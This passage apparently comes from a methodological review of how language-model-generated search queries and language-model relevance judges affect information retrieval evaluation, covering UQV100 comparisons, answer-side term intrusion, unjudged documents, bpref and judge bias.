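Alaofi and colleagues (2023) and Ma and colleagues both use rank-biased overlap with $p=0.9$, which puts about 86% of the weight on the first ten results. Swapping the top two documents in otherwise identical lists gives a score of 0.90, while swapping the ninth and tenth gives 0.995. Kendall's tau penalizes both swaps equally. In its usual form, it also requires both lists to contain the same items, which works for rankings of a fixed set of systems but is rarely true of search results.

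### GPT-3.5 and the UQV100 crowd

In 2023, Alaofi and colleagues ran an early direct test of whether a general language model writes the queries that people write. For each of 99 backstories in UQV100, they measured the share of the crowd's queries that GPT-3.5 reproduced. With exact matching, the share was about 10% at the least successful temperature setting. Ignoring differences in punctuation, word endings, stopwords and word order, one after the other, raised the share to at most 18.7%.

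Part of the shortfall arises because the model wrote fewer queries than the crowd. That best result came at temperature 0.5, where the model wrote 2,999 distinct queries to the crowd's 5,681, so it could have reproduced at most about 53% of the crowd's queries exactly. The result looks better as a share of the model's own queries. The Jaccard overlap of the two sets was 13.5% under the same loose matching, which implies that roughly a third of the model's queries matched one from the crowd.

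The study lacks a human baseline for these figures. A second crowd, given the same backstories, would also fail to reproduce many of the first crowd's queries, especially those that only one person wrote. It is hard to judge how bad 18.7% is without knowing whether a second crowd would reproduce 30% or 60%. Alaofi and colleagues also note that with more participants, people might have written some of the queries that only the model produced.

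The team also ran every query through BM25 and compared the results.

| Queries | Distinct queries per backstory | Distinct documents in the top tens | Rank-biased overlap within the set | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| crowd | 57.4 | 191 | 0.201 | 0.274 |
| GPT-3.5, temperature 0 | 36.8 | 94 | 0.235 | 0.246 |
| GPT-3.5, temperature 0.5 | 30.3 | 94 | 0.220 | 0.249 |
| GPT-3.5, temperature 1 | 27.5 | 105 | 0.235 | 0.240 |

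The model's queries produced a pool of about half as many documents as the crowd's. The crowd had up to twice as many distinct queries, which probably explains part of the gap, but its pool also grew faster when the researchers compared equal numbers of queries.

The overlap in relevant documents was much higher than the overlap in wording. At temperature 1, the two pools shared 43.7% of their relevant documents when the researchers took the top ten results for each query, and 71.1% when they took the top hundred. So generated queries can collect many of the documents that assessors need to grade, even if they aren't worded like people's queries.

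The 71.1% overlap is probably too high, though, because the relevance judgments in UQV100 cover documents that the crowd's own queries retrieved. A relevant page that only the model's queries found would usually have no grade, so it would not count as relevant or lower the overlap. The figure is therefore closer to the share of the crowd's relevant documents that the model's queries also found.

The crowd's queries were significantly more effective than the model's by every measure, although missing judgments may explain some of this gap too. This result contrasts with the idea that models write queries that are easy for retrievers, at least for this model and BM25.

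The crowd's own rank-biased overlap, 0.201, may be the most useful number in the table. Two people with the same backstory typically got quite different results. Ma and colleagues, who also used BM25 on UQV100, report an average overlap between people's and models' rankings of 0.10 to 0.23, depending on the prompt, and describe this as well below a threshold of 0.5. The overlap between people is also well below that threshold. The numbers are not strictly comparable, because the two studies may have averaged differently and Ma and colleagues report the lowest value that their truncated lists allow. Still, 0.23 could be about the same as the overlap between two people's results, while 0.10 looks like a real difference.

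### More models and a second human dataset

*Query-Gen-LLM* (Zendel, Al Lawati and colleagues, 2025) provides the code and prompts for a comparison of eight models on 12 backstories. The models include GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and several versions of Llama and Mistral. The team tried five ways of prompting and dropped two because the queries they produced were too similar to one another and too different from those people wrote.

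Both discarded methods told the model to act as an English-speaking searcher and write the first query it would use for each backstory. One repeated this 100 times with the backstories in shuffled groups, and the other repeated it 50 times with the same list. Each repetition stood in for one person in a crowd study. Crowd queries vary because workers differ in vocabulary and experience, but repeated calls to one model draw from the same probabilities, so the most likely wording keeps recurring.

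The three methods that the team kept use prompts that explicitly request variety. One requests about 100 queries per backstory from "a diverse group of users", another requests 500, and the third specifies each imagined user's search skills, knowledge of the topic and type of query. Some versions of the prompt request between 19 and 101 queries, the range of distinct queries per backstory in UQV100. The first two methods also specify an average query length of five words, so a match in length would be weak evidence of realism, as with the 2023 prompt.

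According to the ADM+S Centre's *Sara Allawati presents research on LLM query generation at CIKM* (2025), a news item from the team's research center, the study compared the generated queries with human datasets collected five years apart. This design improves on the 2023 study because the difference between two human datasets can serve as the baseline that study lacked. If a model's queries differ from a crowd's no more than another crowd's do, the difference is no reason to reject them. The news item reports that the models' queries were diverse but still differed in their patterns from people's, and that the researchers advise caution.

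In a more detailed summary of the same study, Ma and colleagues report that the generated queries varied more in sentence structure than the human ones but led to different evaluation outcomes. Zendel and colleagues concluded that models are not yet a suitable replacement for human searchers in this kind of research. The greater variety in structure is compatible with the smaller pools in the 2023 study because BM25 ignores word order. A model can rearrange a sentence in many ways and retrieve nearly the same pages, whereas a person who picks an unexpected noun may retrieve new ones.

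### Terms that a searcher would learn from the answer

Generated queries can differ from crowd-written ones without being flawed, because one more person would also add something new to the set. Ma and colleagues therefore look for terms that a person would learn only from the search results, like the technical names in the mad cow disease example. A realistic first query can't contain such terms, because before searching, a person knows only the backstory and whatever they knew already.

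The method detects these terms by splitting each query into concepts (words or short phrases) and assigning each concept to a zone. It tries the rules below in order and uses the first that fits.

| Zone | Rule |
|---|---|
| backstory | the concept appears in the backstory, or is a close paraphrase of something there |
| common among people | at least 10% of the workers who wrote queries for this backstory used it |
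| rare among people | at least one worker used it, but fewer than 10% did |
| generic | it is a stopword, a standard task word or another very common word |
| candidate answer-side | no worker used it, and it is typical of the relevant documents |
| unassigned | everything else |

A concept counts as "typical" if it is among the 200 with the highest TF-IDF in the documents that assessors judged relevant and occurs in at least two of those documents. TF-IDF is a weight that is higher for words frequent in some documents but rare in the collection.

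In that example, "symptoms" belongs to the backstory zone. "Affect" is rare among people, since fewer than 2% of workers used it, and "guidance", from the model's query, is generic. The model's terms "prion" and "Creutzfeldt-Jakob" are candidate answer-side terms because they appear in the relevant pages but not in the backstory or any worker's query. Measures of similarity or rarity would treat "affect" and "prion" much alike, because both are unusual words for this backstory, but the zones separate them by whether any worker used the word.

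For each query, Ma and colleagues then compute an intrusion rate:

$$\text{intrusion rate}=\frac{\text{number of candidate answer-side concepts}}{\text{number of non-generic concepts}}$$

Suppose the query about prion disease has six non-generic concepts, and two of them, "prion" and "Creutzfeldt-Jakob", are candidate answer-side concepts. The query's intrusion rate is then 2/6, or 33%. Unassigned concepts count in the denominator, so adding an odd word that is not typical of the relevant pages lowers the rate.

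### How often the models used such terms

The experiment covered all 100 UQV100 backstories and eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Each model wrote about 20 queries per backstory under each of five prompts, 77,004 in total. Three prompts gave the model only the backstory. One of these was plain, one asked for queries a domain expert would write, and one told the model to avoid concepts the backstory doesn't support and showed an example. The other two prompts were controls that also supplied material from the relevant documents, either excerpts or a list of their ten most typical terms.

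Across all five prompts, 7.40% of non-generic concepts were candidate answer-side, and such concepts turned up for 97 of the 100 backstories. That overall rate includes the two controls, which had rates of 8.02% with excerpts and 10.16% with the list of terms. The prompts that resemble ordinary query generation had lower rates:

| Prompt | Intrusion rate | Queries with at least one such concept |
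|---|---|---|
| plain | 6.84% | 33.5% |
| domain expert | 5.60% | 41.5% |
| avoid unsupported concepts | 6.28% | 20.7% |

The plain prompt's rate is about two thirds of the rate for the prompt that included the answer's vocabulary. The models may have learned much of this vocabulary in training and not needed the documents. Alternatively, a good part of the measured rate may be background noise from ordinary words that occur in relevant pages but that no worker happened to type. The rates alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

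When Ma and colleagues averaged the queries for each combination of backstory, prompt and model, the backstory accounted for about 67% of the variation in the intrusion rate, and the prompt and the model for less than 1% each. The figure for the prompt presumably excludes the controls, since their rates differ so much from the others that including them would have raised it. Among individual queries, which vary more by chance, the backstory still accounted for 41%. Average rates ranged from zero for some backstories to 17.2% for one, with a median of 5.78%. This may be because some subjects, like a disease with a technical name, have a specialist vocabulary that a model can draw on, while others, like cooking a familiar dish, don't. With this much variation, a study with a dozen backstories could get a high or a low rate depending on which ones it used.

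The share of queries free of such concepts still varied somewhat by model, from 61.6% for GPT-5.4-nano to 73.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Newer models were not better. The share was 71.9% for GPT-4.1 but only 62.6% for the more capable GPT-5.4, perhaps because it uses more of what it has learned.

### Why the expert prompt looked better and worse

The expert prompt had the lowest intrusion rate in the table and the highest share of affected queries. Both figures are right, because its queries were longer, with an average of 17.9 tokens, compared with 12.2 for the plain prompt. An invented example with 100 queries for each prompt shows how this works:

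| Prompt | Concepts per query | Affected queries | Answer-side concepts in total | Intrusion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain | 8 | 34 | 55 | 55/800 = 6.9% |
| expert | 12 | 42 | 67 | 67/1,200 = 5.6% |

The expert queries contain more answer-side concepts, spread over more queries, but other concepts increase even more, so the answer-side concepts make up a smaller share of the total. When Ma and colleagues counted single words instead of whole concepts, the rate was higher for the expert prompt than for the plain prompt. The share of affected queries is a better measure of how many queries in a test set are unrealistic, because the extra words don't dilute it.

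UQV100 workers wrote about five words per query, while even the plain prompt produced queries more than twice as long. A check for answer-side terms could pass a 15-word query that few people would type.

### What the terms do to a search

To test whether these concepts affect retrieval, Ma and colleagues deleted them from 14,755 queries. The average nDCG@10 fell by 0.066 points, more than when they deleted the same number of other content words. The average fell from 0.165 to 0.117 for queries with one such concept, and from 0.208 to 0.116 for queries with two or more.

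This result follows partly from the definition. A concept counts as answer-side only if it is typical of documents that assessors judged relevant, so removing it is bound to hurt a system that matches words. The experiment still shows that the effect is large enough to matter for a single query. A generated query that contains the right technical term can overstate how well a retriever would serve a worried friend typing their own search.

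Answer-side terms did not always help. When the researchers added the topic's rarest such term to each of 289 clean queries, nDCG@10 fell slightly. Over the whole collection, the intrusion rate explained less than 2% of the variation in scores after the analysis controlled for prompt and query length. It also did not explain why generated queries retrieved so many more unjudged documents than human queries did. Removing answer-side terms would therefore make individual queries more believable, but it wouldn't make generated queries' scores match those of human queries.

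### Prompting against filtering

Telling a model to stay within the backstory reduced the share of affected queries from 33.5% with the plain prompt to 20.7%.

Selecting queries after generation worked better. For each backstory, Ma and colleagues had between 455 and 770 candidates from the eight models and the three ordinary prompts, and they picked the one with the fewest answer-side concepts. The chosen query had none for 99 of the 100 backstories, and the average intrusion rate was 0.06%, compared with 6.23% for a random pick. Five candidates per backstory were enough for 95% of the backstories.

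The selected queries were somewhat less effective, with an nDCG@10 of 0.157 compared with 0.176 for random picks. The team then also required a query's share of concepts common among people to be at least the median for the candidates. This raised the score to 0.174 and still left 99 backstories with a clean query.

For backstories with persistent problems, the team listed the offending concepts in the prompt and told the models to avoid them. About 95% of the 930 new queries did. The rate was 98.3% for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, and 86.7% for GPT-5.4-nano. All 40 backstories in this test now had at least one clean query, including the one for which selection had failed.

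These success rates are limited evidence because the same automatic labels were used both to choose the queries and to evaluate the choice. Success for 99 backstories means that each had at least one candidate in which the method detected no answer-side terms. Any such terms that the labels miss will pass through the filter.

Labeling a concept is also difficult in practice, because it requires many human queries for the same backstory, along with relevance judgments to show which terms are typical of the answer. A team that has both has little need for generated queries, but a team building a new collection has neither and can use only the prompt, which leaves a fifth of the queries affected. People could still read the queries and strike out terms that a searcher wouldn't know, though this would take up much of the time that generation saves.

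### Checking the labels

The researchers call the automatic label "candidate answer-side" because it can be wrong. To find out how often it is, they had three annotators examine 220 flagged concepts. The annotators saw the backstory, the query and the concept, and decided where a typical searcher could have got the concept before searching.

| Source, according to the annotators | Share of flagged concepts |
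|---|---|
| it would take research to know | 45.5% |
| personal experience | 22.7% |
| common knowledge | 22.3% |
| the backstory | 9.5% |

Precision is the share of flagged items that are correct. Strict precision, which counts only concepts that require research, was 45.5%, below the 50% threshold that Ma and colleagues set before the experiment. Relaxed precision, which also counts personal experience, was 68.2% overall and 78.2% for concepts that are especially rare in the collection.

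The backstory cases are plain errors, mostly failures to combine words. One backstory mentions "fistula" and "treatment" separately, so the method missed "fistula treatment". Allowing for such combinations removed about a tenth of the flagged concepts.

The two middle rows are harder to interpret. Ma and colleagues regard them as a second form of intrusion, in which a searcher could know the term but would be more likely to come across it while browsing than to type it in a first query. They may be right, but the annotators judged where a term could come from, not whether anyone would type it. The only evidence that searchers wouldn't type these terms is that no worker did, and a term was flagged only if no worker had typed it.

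The ordinary prompts had an average intrusion rate of 6.2%. If 45.5% of the flags are right, about 2.8% of non-generic concepts really come from the answer, or about 4.3% using the relaxed precision figure. Both are rough estimates, because the annotated sample was not drawn for this purpose and the method misses some cases. The measured rate also depends on how many typical terms are counted, and it fell from 6.2% to 1.9% when the team used only the top ten instead of 200. The ranking of the prompts stayed the same at every setting, so the comparison between prompts is more reliable than any single rate.

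Language models could not replace the human annotators. When six models classified the same concepts, they labeled as common knowledge 16 to 32% of those that people had marked as requiring research. Agreement between pairs of models reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.79, but agreement between models and people was only 0.21 to 0.37. The high agreement among models more likely reflects similar training than correct labels, since all of them were trained on text about topics such as prion diseases, which few people know well. A model that judges whether generated queries are realistic may therefore approve the terms that make them unrealistic.

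### What a crowd sample can miss

Everything in this method depends on the fact that no worker used a concept, and for rare words that is weak evidence. If 1% of searchers would use a term, the chance that it is missing from $n$ independent queries is $0.99^n$. For 100 queries, that is 37%. The number of queries per backstory in UQV100 ranges from 49 to 250, with a median of 77, so the risk varies:

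| Queries for the backstory | Chance that a term used by 1% of searchers is missing |
|---|---|
| 49 | 61% |
| 77 | 46% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 250 | 8% |

Many terms may be this rare, appearing in only 1% of human queries. If one backstory had 50 such terms, about 18 would be missing from a sample of 100 human queries, and the method would flag any of those 18 that a model used and that were typical of the relevant pages. The models also had far more chances to produce rare terms, with about 770 queries per backstory. If they used one of these terms as often as people do, it would occur about eight times in the generated set but would still have a 37% chance of being absent from the 100 human queries.

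Ma and colleagues acknowledge that more human queries could move some flagged concepts into the "rare among people" zone, so they do not claim that models cross the boundary more than people do. The people in UQV100 have an intrusion rate of zero by definition. Removing one worker at a time, labeling that worker's query against the remaining workers' queries, and averaging the rates would give a fairer human figure. If that figure were 4%, for example, most of the models' 6.2% would be normal variation.

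People do use words that aren't in the backstory. *Understanding and Modeling Heterogeneous Search Behavior* (Abu Onq, Ma and colleagues, 2026) sorts these words into two groups. Some replace a word in the backstory with a misspelling, abbreviation or synonym. Others add something, such as a named entity, a resource or a type of information like "tutorial". A Maryland angler who knows that the state's Department of Natural Resources sells the licenses might add "dnr" to the query. That abbreviation probably appears on the relevant pages, but a crowd with few Marylanders might never type it, so the method could flag a word that comes from ordinary local knowledge.

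This example also shows that a larger crowd would not be enough if its workers did not represent real searchers. The 37% is calculated as if the workers were a random sample of searchers, but they were paid recruits who imagined a need. Someone who really has a friend with worrying symptoms may have heard a doctor use the technical name. Abu Onq and colleagues also point out that crowd collections lack demographic data, so nobody can adjust them to match a search engine's users. The adjustment could matter, because their study found age to be the most consistent predictor of how people word a query.

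That study allows a small but direct check on the labels. Its 64 participants each wrote a first query for the same six UQV100 backstories, which they saw as images so they couldn't copy the text. If any of those queries contains a term that Ma and colleagues' method flagged for that backstory, at least one person could think of the term before searching. For a backstory with 100 crowd queries, adding these 64 would lower the chance of missing a term from 37% to 19% if 1% of searchers use it.

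## Missing relevance judgments and changed system rankings

The generated queries in Ma and colleagues' experiment retrieved many documents without relevance judgments, and answer-side terms did not explain why. Standard scoring counts unjudged documents as irrelevant, so a variant can retrieve better documents than its seed query and still score lower.

Suppose a seed query about Maryland fishing licenses and a variant of it each return ten pages. Assessors judged all ten of the seed query's pages but only six of the variant's. In the table, 1 means relevant, 0 means irrelevant and "?" means unjudged.

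| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seed query | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| variant, recorded grades | ? | 1 | ? | 1 | 0 | ? | 1 | 0 | ? | 0 |
| variant, if assessors had seen every page | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the collection already has at least ten relevant pages for this need, the best possible DCG is 4.54, and new judgments don't change it. The scores are then:

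| Scoring | DCG | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| seed query | 2.75 | 0.61 |
| variant, unjudged pages count as irrelevant | 1.39 | 0.31 |
| variant, every page judged | 3.20 | 0.70 |

The experimenter would report that rewording lowered the score by 0.30, when it actually raised it by 0.10. They could tell from the recorded grades alone that the variant's measured score of 0.31 is unreliable. If all four unjudged pages were relevant, the variant would score 0.78, so its true score could be anywhere from 0.31 to 0.78. Studies could report this range along with the judged ratio, the share of retrieved documents that have a relevance judgment (here 0.6).

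### Judged ratios for human and generated queries

Ma and colleagues measured what share of BM25's top ten results for UQV100 had relevance judgments. The table's last column gives bpref, a score designed for incomplete judgments.

| Queries | Judged ratio | nDCG@10 | bpref |
|---|---|---|---|
| crowd workers | 0.91 | 0.203 | 0.169 |
| model, told to avoid unsupported concepts | 0.74 | 0.180 | 0.192 |
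| model, plain prompt | 0.59 | 0.161 | 0.213 |
| model, domain expert | 0.47 | 0.140 | 0.214 |
| model, shown relevant excerpts | 0.57 | 0.178 | 0.238 |
| model, shown typical terms | 0.59 | 0.182 | 0.244 |

The crowd's ratio is high largely because the judging pool came from the crowd's own queries. A new crowd's ratio would presumably also fall below 0.91. An experimenter could estimate how far by taking one worker at a time, hiding the judgments that only that worker's query added to the pool, and rescoring the query.

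Generated queries are longer than crowdsourced ones, but length doesn't fully explain the gap, which remained when Ma and colleagues compared queries of equal token length. Vocabulary clearly contributes, since adding one rare answer-side term to otherwise clean queries lowered their judged ratio from 0.66 to 0.58.

A rough calculation suggests that the crowd's lead depends on the unjudged documents being less than about half as good as the judged ones. The expert queries scored 0.140 with 47% of their results judged, which scales to about 0.30 for a fully judged list. The crowd's queries scale to about 0.22. The two sets would score equally if unjudged documents contributed 46% as much to the score as judged ones, on average. The threshold is 44% for the plain prompt and 51% for the prompt that restricts concepts. The calculation ignores the ranks at which the unjudged documents appear.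 The unjudged documents may well be that much worse, because a page retrieved by an unusual query isn't necessarily useful.

### What bpref can correct

Buckley and Voorhees introduced bpref in 2004. It asks how often documents judged irrelevant appear above documents judged relevant, and it skips documents without a judgment. For a query with $R$ known relevant documents and at least as many judged irrelevant ones, it is

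$$\mathrm{bpref}=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r}\left(1-\frac{\min(n_r,R)}{R}\right)$$

The sum in bpref runs over the relevant documents that the system retrieved, and $n_r$ is the number of judged irrelevant documents ranked above document $r$. Adding an unjudged document at the top of the ranking lowers nDCG@10 because it pushes every other document down, but it leaves bpref unchanged.

In the table, nDCG@10 is lower for every set of generated queries than for the crowd's queries, while bpref is higher. Ma and colleagues conclude that the generated queries found relevant documents outside the original pool, and that nDCG@10 underestimates those queries. They are probably right about the direction of the error, but nDCG@10 also covers only the top ten results, while bpref in its standard form covers the whole ranking. A long query with many related terms might put fewer relevant documents in the top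 ten and more further down, which would produce the same pattern even with complete judgments.

The pattern reversed when a neural re-ranker sorted BM25's top 100 documents. The crowd's queries then had a bpref of 0.209, and the generated ones had between 0.140 and 0.187. Ma and colleagues' explanation, that the re-ranker moved unjudged documents up the list, can't account for this if the judged documents stayed in the same order, because bpref would not change. The 100-document limit may be the cause. A known relevant document outside the limit adds nothing to the sum but still counts in $R$, and unjudged documents leave less room for known relevant ones. The re-ranker may also perform worse on long queries. In either case, switching to bpref doesn't show which set of queries is more effective.

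### Small edits and free rewrites

In Penha and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the number of judged documents in the top ten rose by an average of 4.30% on TREC-DL-2019 and 0.36% on ANTIQUE. Their variants usually changed only one word or a few letters, so the rest of the query still matched documents similar to those the seed query retrieves.

But the average covers all their kinds of change, so the share of judged documents could still have fallen for typos. That would distort the scores less than it might seem to. If "fihsing" makes BM25 return pages about driving licenses, those pages may have no judgment for the fishing query, but counting them as irrelevant is correct. A good paraphrase is more likely to retrieve pages that are unjudged but relevant. Two sets of variants with the same judged ratio can therefore have very different scoring errors.

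Free rewrites left many more judgments missing. Alaofi and colleagues ran their demographic variants on the queries of TREC's Deep Learning tracks for 2021 and 2022, known as DL21 and DL22. On average, 41% of the judgments for the top ten results were missing on DL21 and 48% on DL22. Similar systems have few missing judgments on the original queries. On DL21, *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* reports a judged ratio of 1.00 for BM25 and about 0.96 for monoT5, a re-ranker that Alaofi and colleagues also used. The rewriting therefore probably caused most of the missing judgments. The size of the collection may have contributed, since DL21 and DL22 use 138 million passages and TREC-DL-2019 uses 8.8 million.

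Missing judgments can also put a new system at a disadvantage even when the query is unchanged. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* tested Rank1, a family of re-rankers that write out their reasoning before deciding whether a passage is relevant. Its judged ratio on DL21 was 0.71 to 0.78, compared with 0.97 for another family, RankLLaMA. Rank1 also scored lower, but it's unclear how much of the difference is real. Comparing two such systems on free rewrites would add this problem to the missing judgments caused by changing the query.

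### Filling the gaps with a language model

Hiring people to judge every new document would remove the main advantage of a test collection, so researchers now often use a language model instead. *LLMs Can Patch Up Missing Relevance Judgments in Evaluation* (Upadhyay, Kamalloo and Lin, 2024) tested this by removing relevant documents from the judgments of three TREC Deep Learning datasets and having a model label them. With only 10% of the judgments left, the average Kendall's tau with the original judgments was 0.92 for GPT-3.5 and 0.87 for Vicuña-7B, a small open model.

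The documents were removed at random, however, so the gaps affected all systems in much the same way. Query variants create gaps mainly among documents that use different words from the seed query, and some systems retrieve more of these documents than others.

Abbasiantaeb, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Use Large Language Models to Fill Relevance Judgment Holes?*, ran a more realistic test on TREC iKAT, a conversational search collection with 28 runs (sets of results that systems submitted, including baselines). For each run in turn, they removed the judgments for documents that only that run had retrieved and had a large language model judge those documents instead. The run moved up or down in the ranking depending on the model, and the effect was larger when more judgments were missing.

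This happens because the model and the assessors apply different grading standards. With one example in its prompt, ChatGPT gave the top grade to 222 of 917 passages, while the assessors had given it to 23. If such a lenient judge grades only the new documents, a run gains from every document it retrieved that the assessors had not judged. A query variant would gain in the same way. In the fishing example, a judge that also called the irrelevant page at rank 6 relevant would give the variant 0.78, more than its true score of 0.70, while the seed query would still be scored with the stricter human grades. Abbasiantaeb and colleagues recommend having the model label the whole pool, so that the same judge grades every document.

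### Judging against the seed query

Alaofi and colleagues had GPT-4o label the top ten passages from each of their 15 systems for every seed query and variant. This produced about 146,000 labels, including 13,000 for passages that NIST assessors had already judged.

At first, they showed GPT-4o the seed query and asked whether each passage was relevant to it. They noticed that the labels favored results retrieved with the seed query, but they don't say by how much. A likely reason is that the seed query tends to retrieve passages containing its own words, and language models overrate such passages. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, a review by Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), cites an earlier experiment showing that most models will sometimes call an irrelevant passage relevant if someone inserts the query's words into it at random.

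The team then wrote backstories for the seed queries and had GPT-4o judge the passages against these backstories. A backstory describes the information need without treating any one query wording as the standard, but it may still repeat the seed query's main terms, so some of the bias could remain.

The results give some reason to think that little of the bias remained. On DL21, most systems still scored highest with the seed queries, but on DL22 many kinds of variant did better than the seeds. The same judge labeled both, so a strong remaining bias should have appeared in both years. Alaofi and colleagues suggest that the passage collection favors the DL21 seeds because its builders had added relevant passages that Bing found for those queries. The DL22 organizers chose queries that had not contributed passages in this way.

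GPT-4o's agreement with the NIST assessors was moderate:

| Measure | DL21 | DL22 | Agreement between people on other collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| relevant or not, Cohen's kappa | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.41 and 0.52 |
| four grades, Krippendorff's alpha | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.41 to 0.69 |
| relevant-or-not labels that differ | 25% | 20% | |

Krippendorff's alpha resembles kappa, but it penalizes a three-grade disagreement more than a one-grade disagreement. By both measures, GPT-4o agreed with the assessors about as well as assessors on other collections agreed with each other. But this comparison covers only passages that NIST had judged, and assessors saw most of those because systems had retrieved them for the seed queries. Nobody has checked GPT-4o's labels for the other 91% of the pairs, where they matter most.

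An experimenter could check the model's relevance judgments by having assessors grade 300 unjudged passages retrieved by seed queries and 300 retrieved by variants, without telling them which query retrieved each passage. Samples of this size would usually reveal a difference of ten percentage points in the model's error rate between the two groups.

### When related models write, judge and rank

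Agreement with people is not enough if the judge shares its mistakes with a system under test. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) uses BM25 to illustrate the danger. If the ten documents that BM25 ranks highest were defined as the relevant ones, BM25 would get a perfect score, and nobody would accept that as a test. Using one language model as both re-ranker and judge comes close to this, because the model sorts documents by its own estimate of relevance and is then scored against the same estimate.

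*Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* tested eight re-rankers from three families as judges. Each judge tended to give the highest scores to its own re-ranker and others in its family. RankLLaMA-7B ranked itself first and RankLLaMA-13B second, while RankLLaMA-13B ranked itself first and RankLLaMA-7B second. The RankLLaMA and monoT5 judges both scored each other's re-rankers above Rank1, which they sometimes scored little better than plain BM25.

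Some of these judges still ranked the full set of TREC systems much as people did. On DL22, a Rank1 judge's ranking of 60 runs had a tau of 0.94 with the human ranking. Most of those runs are not closely related to the judge, so strongly favoring the few that are hardly affects tau. A high tau is therefore weak evidence that a judge is fair to a particular system.

Balog and colleagues tested for a broader bias toward re-rankers built on language models. They left out unjudged passages and compared real re-rankers with an artificial ranking that sorts BM25's top 100 passages by human grade. The table shows nDCG@10 on TREC-DL-2019.

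| Ranking | Human grades | Grades from Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.506 | 0.712 |
| RankT5 re-ranker | 0.731 | 0.916 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash re-ranker | 0.747 | 0.947 |
| sorted by human grades | 0.892 | 0.864 |

With the model's grades, both re-rankers overtook the ranking sorted by human grades. Balog and colleagues call this a significant bias toward rankers that use language models. However, the sorted ranking has a built-in advantage when it is scored with the same human grades that sorted it. It would lose some of that advantage with any other judge, including a second group of people. The re-rankers' lead over BM25, which has no such advantage, was about the same with both judges (0.24 and 0.24 for Gemini, 0.23 and 0.20 for RankT5). The experiment shows that the model and the re-rankers agree on relevance in ways that the assessors don't, but not that the model exaggerates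 the re-rankers' lead over a lexical retriever.

System builders can also deliberately exploit automatic relevance judgments. *Judging the Judges* (2025) describes a run that Clarke and Dietz built with the same approach as the automatic judge of TREC's 2024 RAG Track. Balog and colleagues report that the run ranked 5th with automatic judgments and 28th with manual ones.

With generated query variants, the model also writes queries. Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, using TREC's 2023 Deep Learning track, which has 51 real queries plus 18 written by GPT-4 and 13 by T5. People and GPT-4 both judged the results of 35 systems. The researchers used a regression to estimate how much each factor changed nDCG and mean average precision (MAP), a score that rewards finding all the relevant documents early.

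| Factor | Change in MAP | Change in nDCG |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 wrote the query, people judged | +0.030 | +0.059 |
| further change if GPT-4 judged that query | +0.026 | −0.040 |
| GPT-4 judged instead of people | +0.069 | +0.207 |
| further change if the system used GPT | +0.032 | +0.018 (not significant) |

GPT-4's generally lenient judging has by far the largest effect, raising all systems' scores. Its bias toward GPT-based systems is small and appears clearly only in MAP, and its bias on queries it generated is positive for one of the two scores and negative for the other. Rahmani and colleagues conclude that synthetic data distorts absolute scores more than comparisons between systems.

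The regression can't show whether GPT-4's queries favor GPT-based systems, because it has no term for the interaction between query writer and system, or between query writer, system and judge. The 18 GPT-4 queries also express different information needs from the real queries, so their higher scores may come from easier topics. A stronger test would have people and a model write queries for the same backstories, then test each combination of writer, judge and re-ranker, using several judges and several families of re-rankers.

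In Alaofi and colleagues' study, GPT-4 wrote the variants and GPT-4o judged the results, but none of the 15 systems used a GPT model, which rules out the most direct kind of circularity. GPT-4o may still have overrated passages that GPT-4's wording retrieved, which would make the variants look more effective relative to the seeds. Judging the results with a second model might not reveal this bias, because models' judgments often agree more with each other than with people's, as *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work.

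*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* advises against using a judging procedure that may also be part of a system under test. Alaofi and colleagues are less strict in their 2024 chapter on generative retrieval, where they regard the judge as a slower, better search system that can evaluate a faster one, as long as human assessments still anchor the results.

### Lower scores and changed rankings

Whoever judges the documents, a change of wording can lower every system's score without affecting which system is best. The average score of system $s$ on a set of queries $p$ can be written as

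$$\text{score}(s,p)=\mu+a_s+b_p+c_{sp}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_s$ is the system's general advantage, $b_p$ is how easy or hard the query set is, and $c_{sp}$ is any further gain or loss for that system on that set. Since $b_p$ is the same for every system, it can't change their order. Two systems trade places only if the difference between their $c$ terms outweighs the difference between their $a$ terms.

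Suppose system A scores 0.60 on the seed queries and system B scores 0.50. If both scores drop by 0.20 on misspelled variants, A still ranks higher, at 0.40 to 0.30. If A's score drops by 0.20 but B's drops by only 0.05, B ranks higher, at 0.45 to 0.40. When a study reports only the average drop across systems, readers can't tell whether the ranking changed.

Alaofi and colleagues used an analysis of variance to separate the two effects. The profile behind a variant had a large effect on scores overall, and the child and misspelling profiles gave the lowest scores for all systems. But the interaction between system and profile, which corresponds to $c_{sp}$, had an effect size of 0.010 on DL21 and 0.016 on DL22. They count effect sizes up to 0.06 as small.

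### How rankings can differ without a significant reversal

The rankings still differed from profile to profile. The average tau between the rankings for two profiles was 0.69 to 0.77, depending on the dataset and the type of profile, well below the usual threshold of 0.9. Yet the share of system pairs in which one system was significantly better with one profile and significantly worse with another was 0.00 in every comparison.

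Both results hold because tau counts every swap, including those between systems that are practically tied. The 15 systems form 105 pairs. For the named personas on DL21, the average shares correspond to roughly these numbers of pairs:

| Difference between the two systems | Same order with both profiles | Opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| significant with both profiles | 50 | 0 |
| significant with one profile | 1 | 0 |
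| significant with neither profile | 40 | 14 |

Tau is then (91 − 14)/105, or 0.73, which matches the reported 0.74 apart from rounding. All 14 swaps are between systems that the test couldn't separate with either profile.

The choice of systems made close pairs likely. Nine of the 15 are lexical and use three similar scoring formulas, each alone and with each of two methods of adding terms to the query. These nine form 36 of the 105 pairs, and a swap in rank between two of them would matter little to someone choosing between BM25 and a dense retriever.

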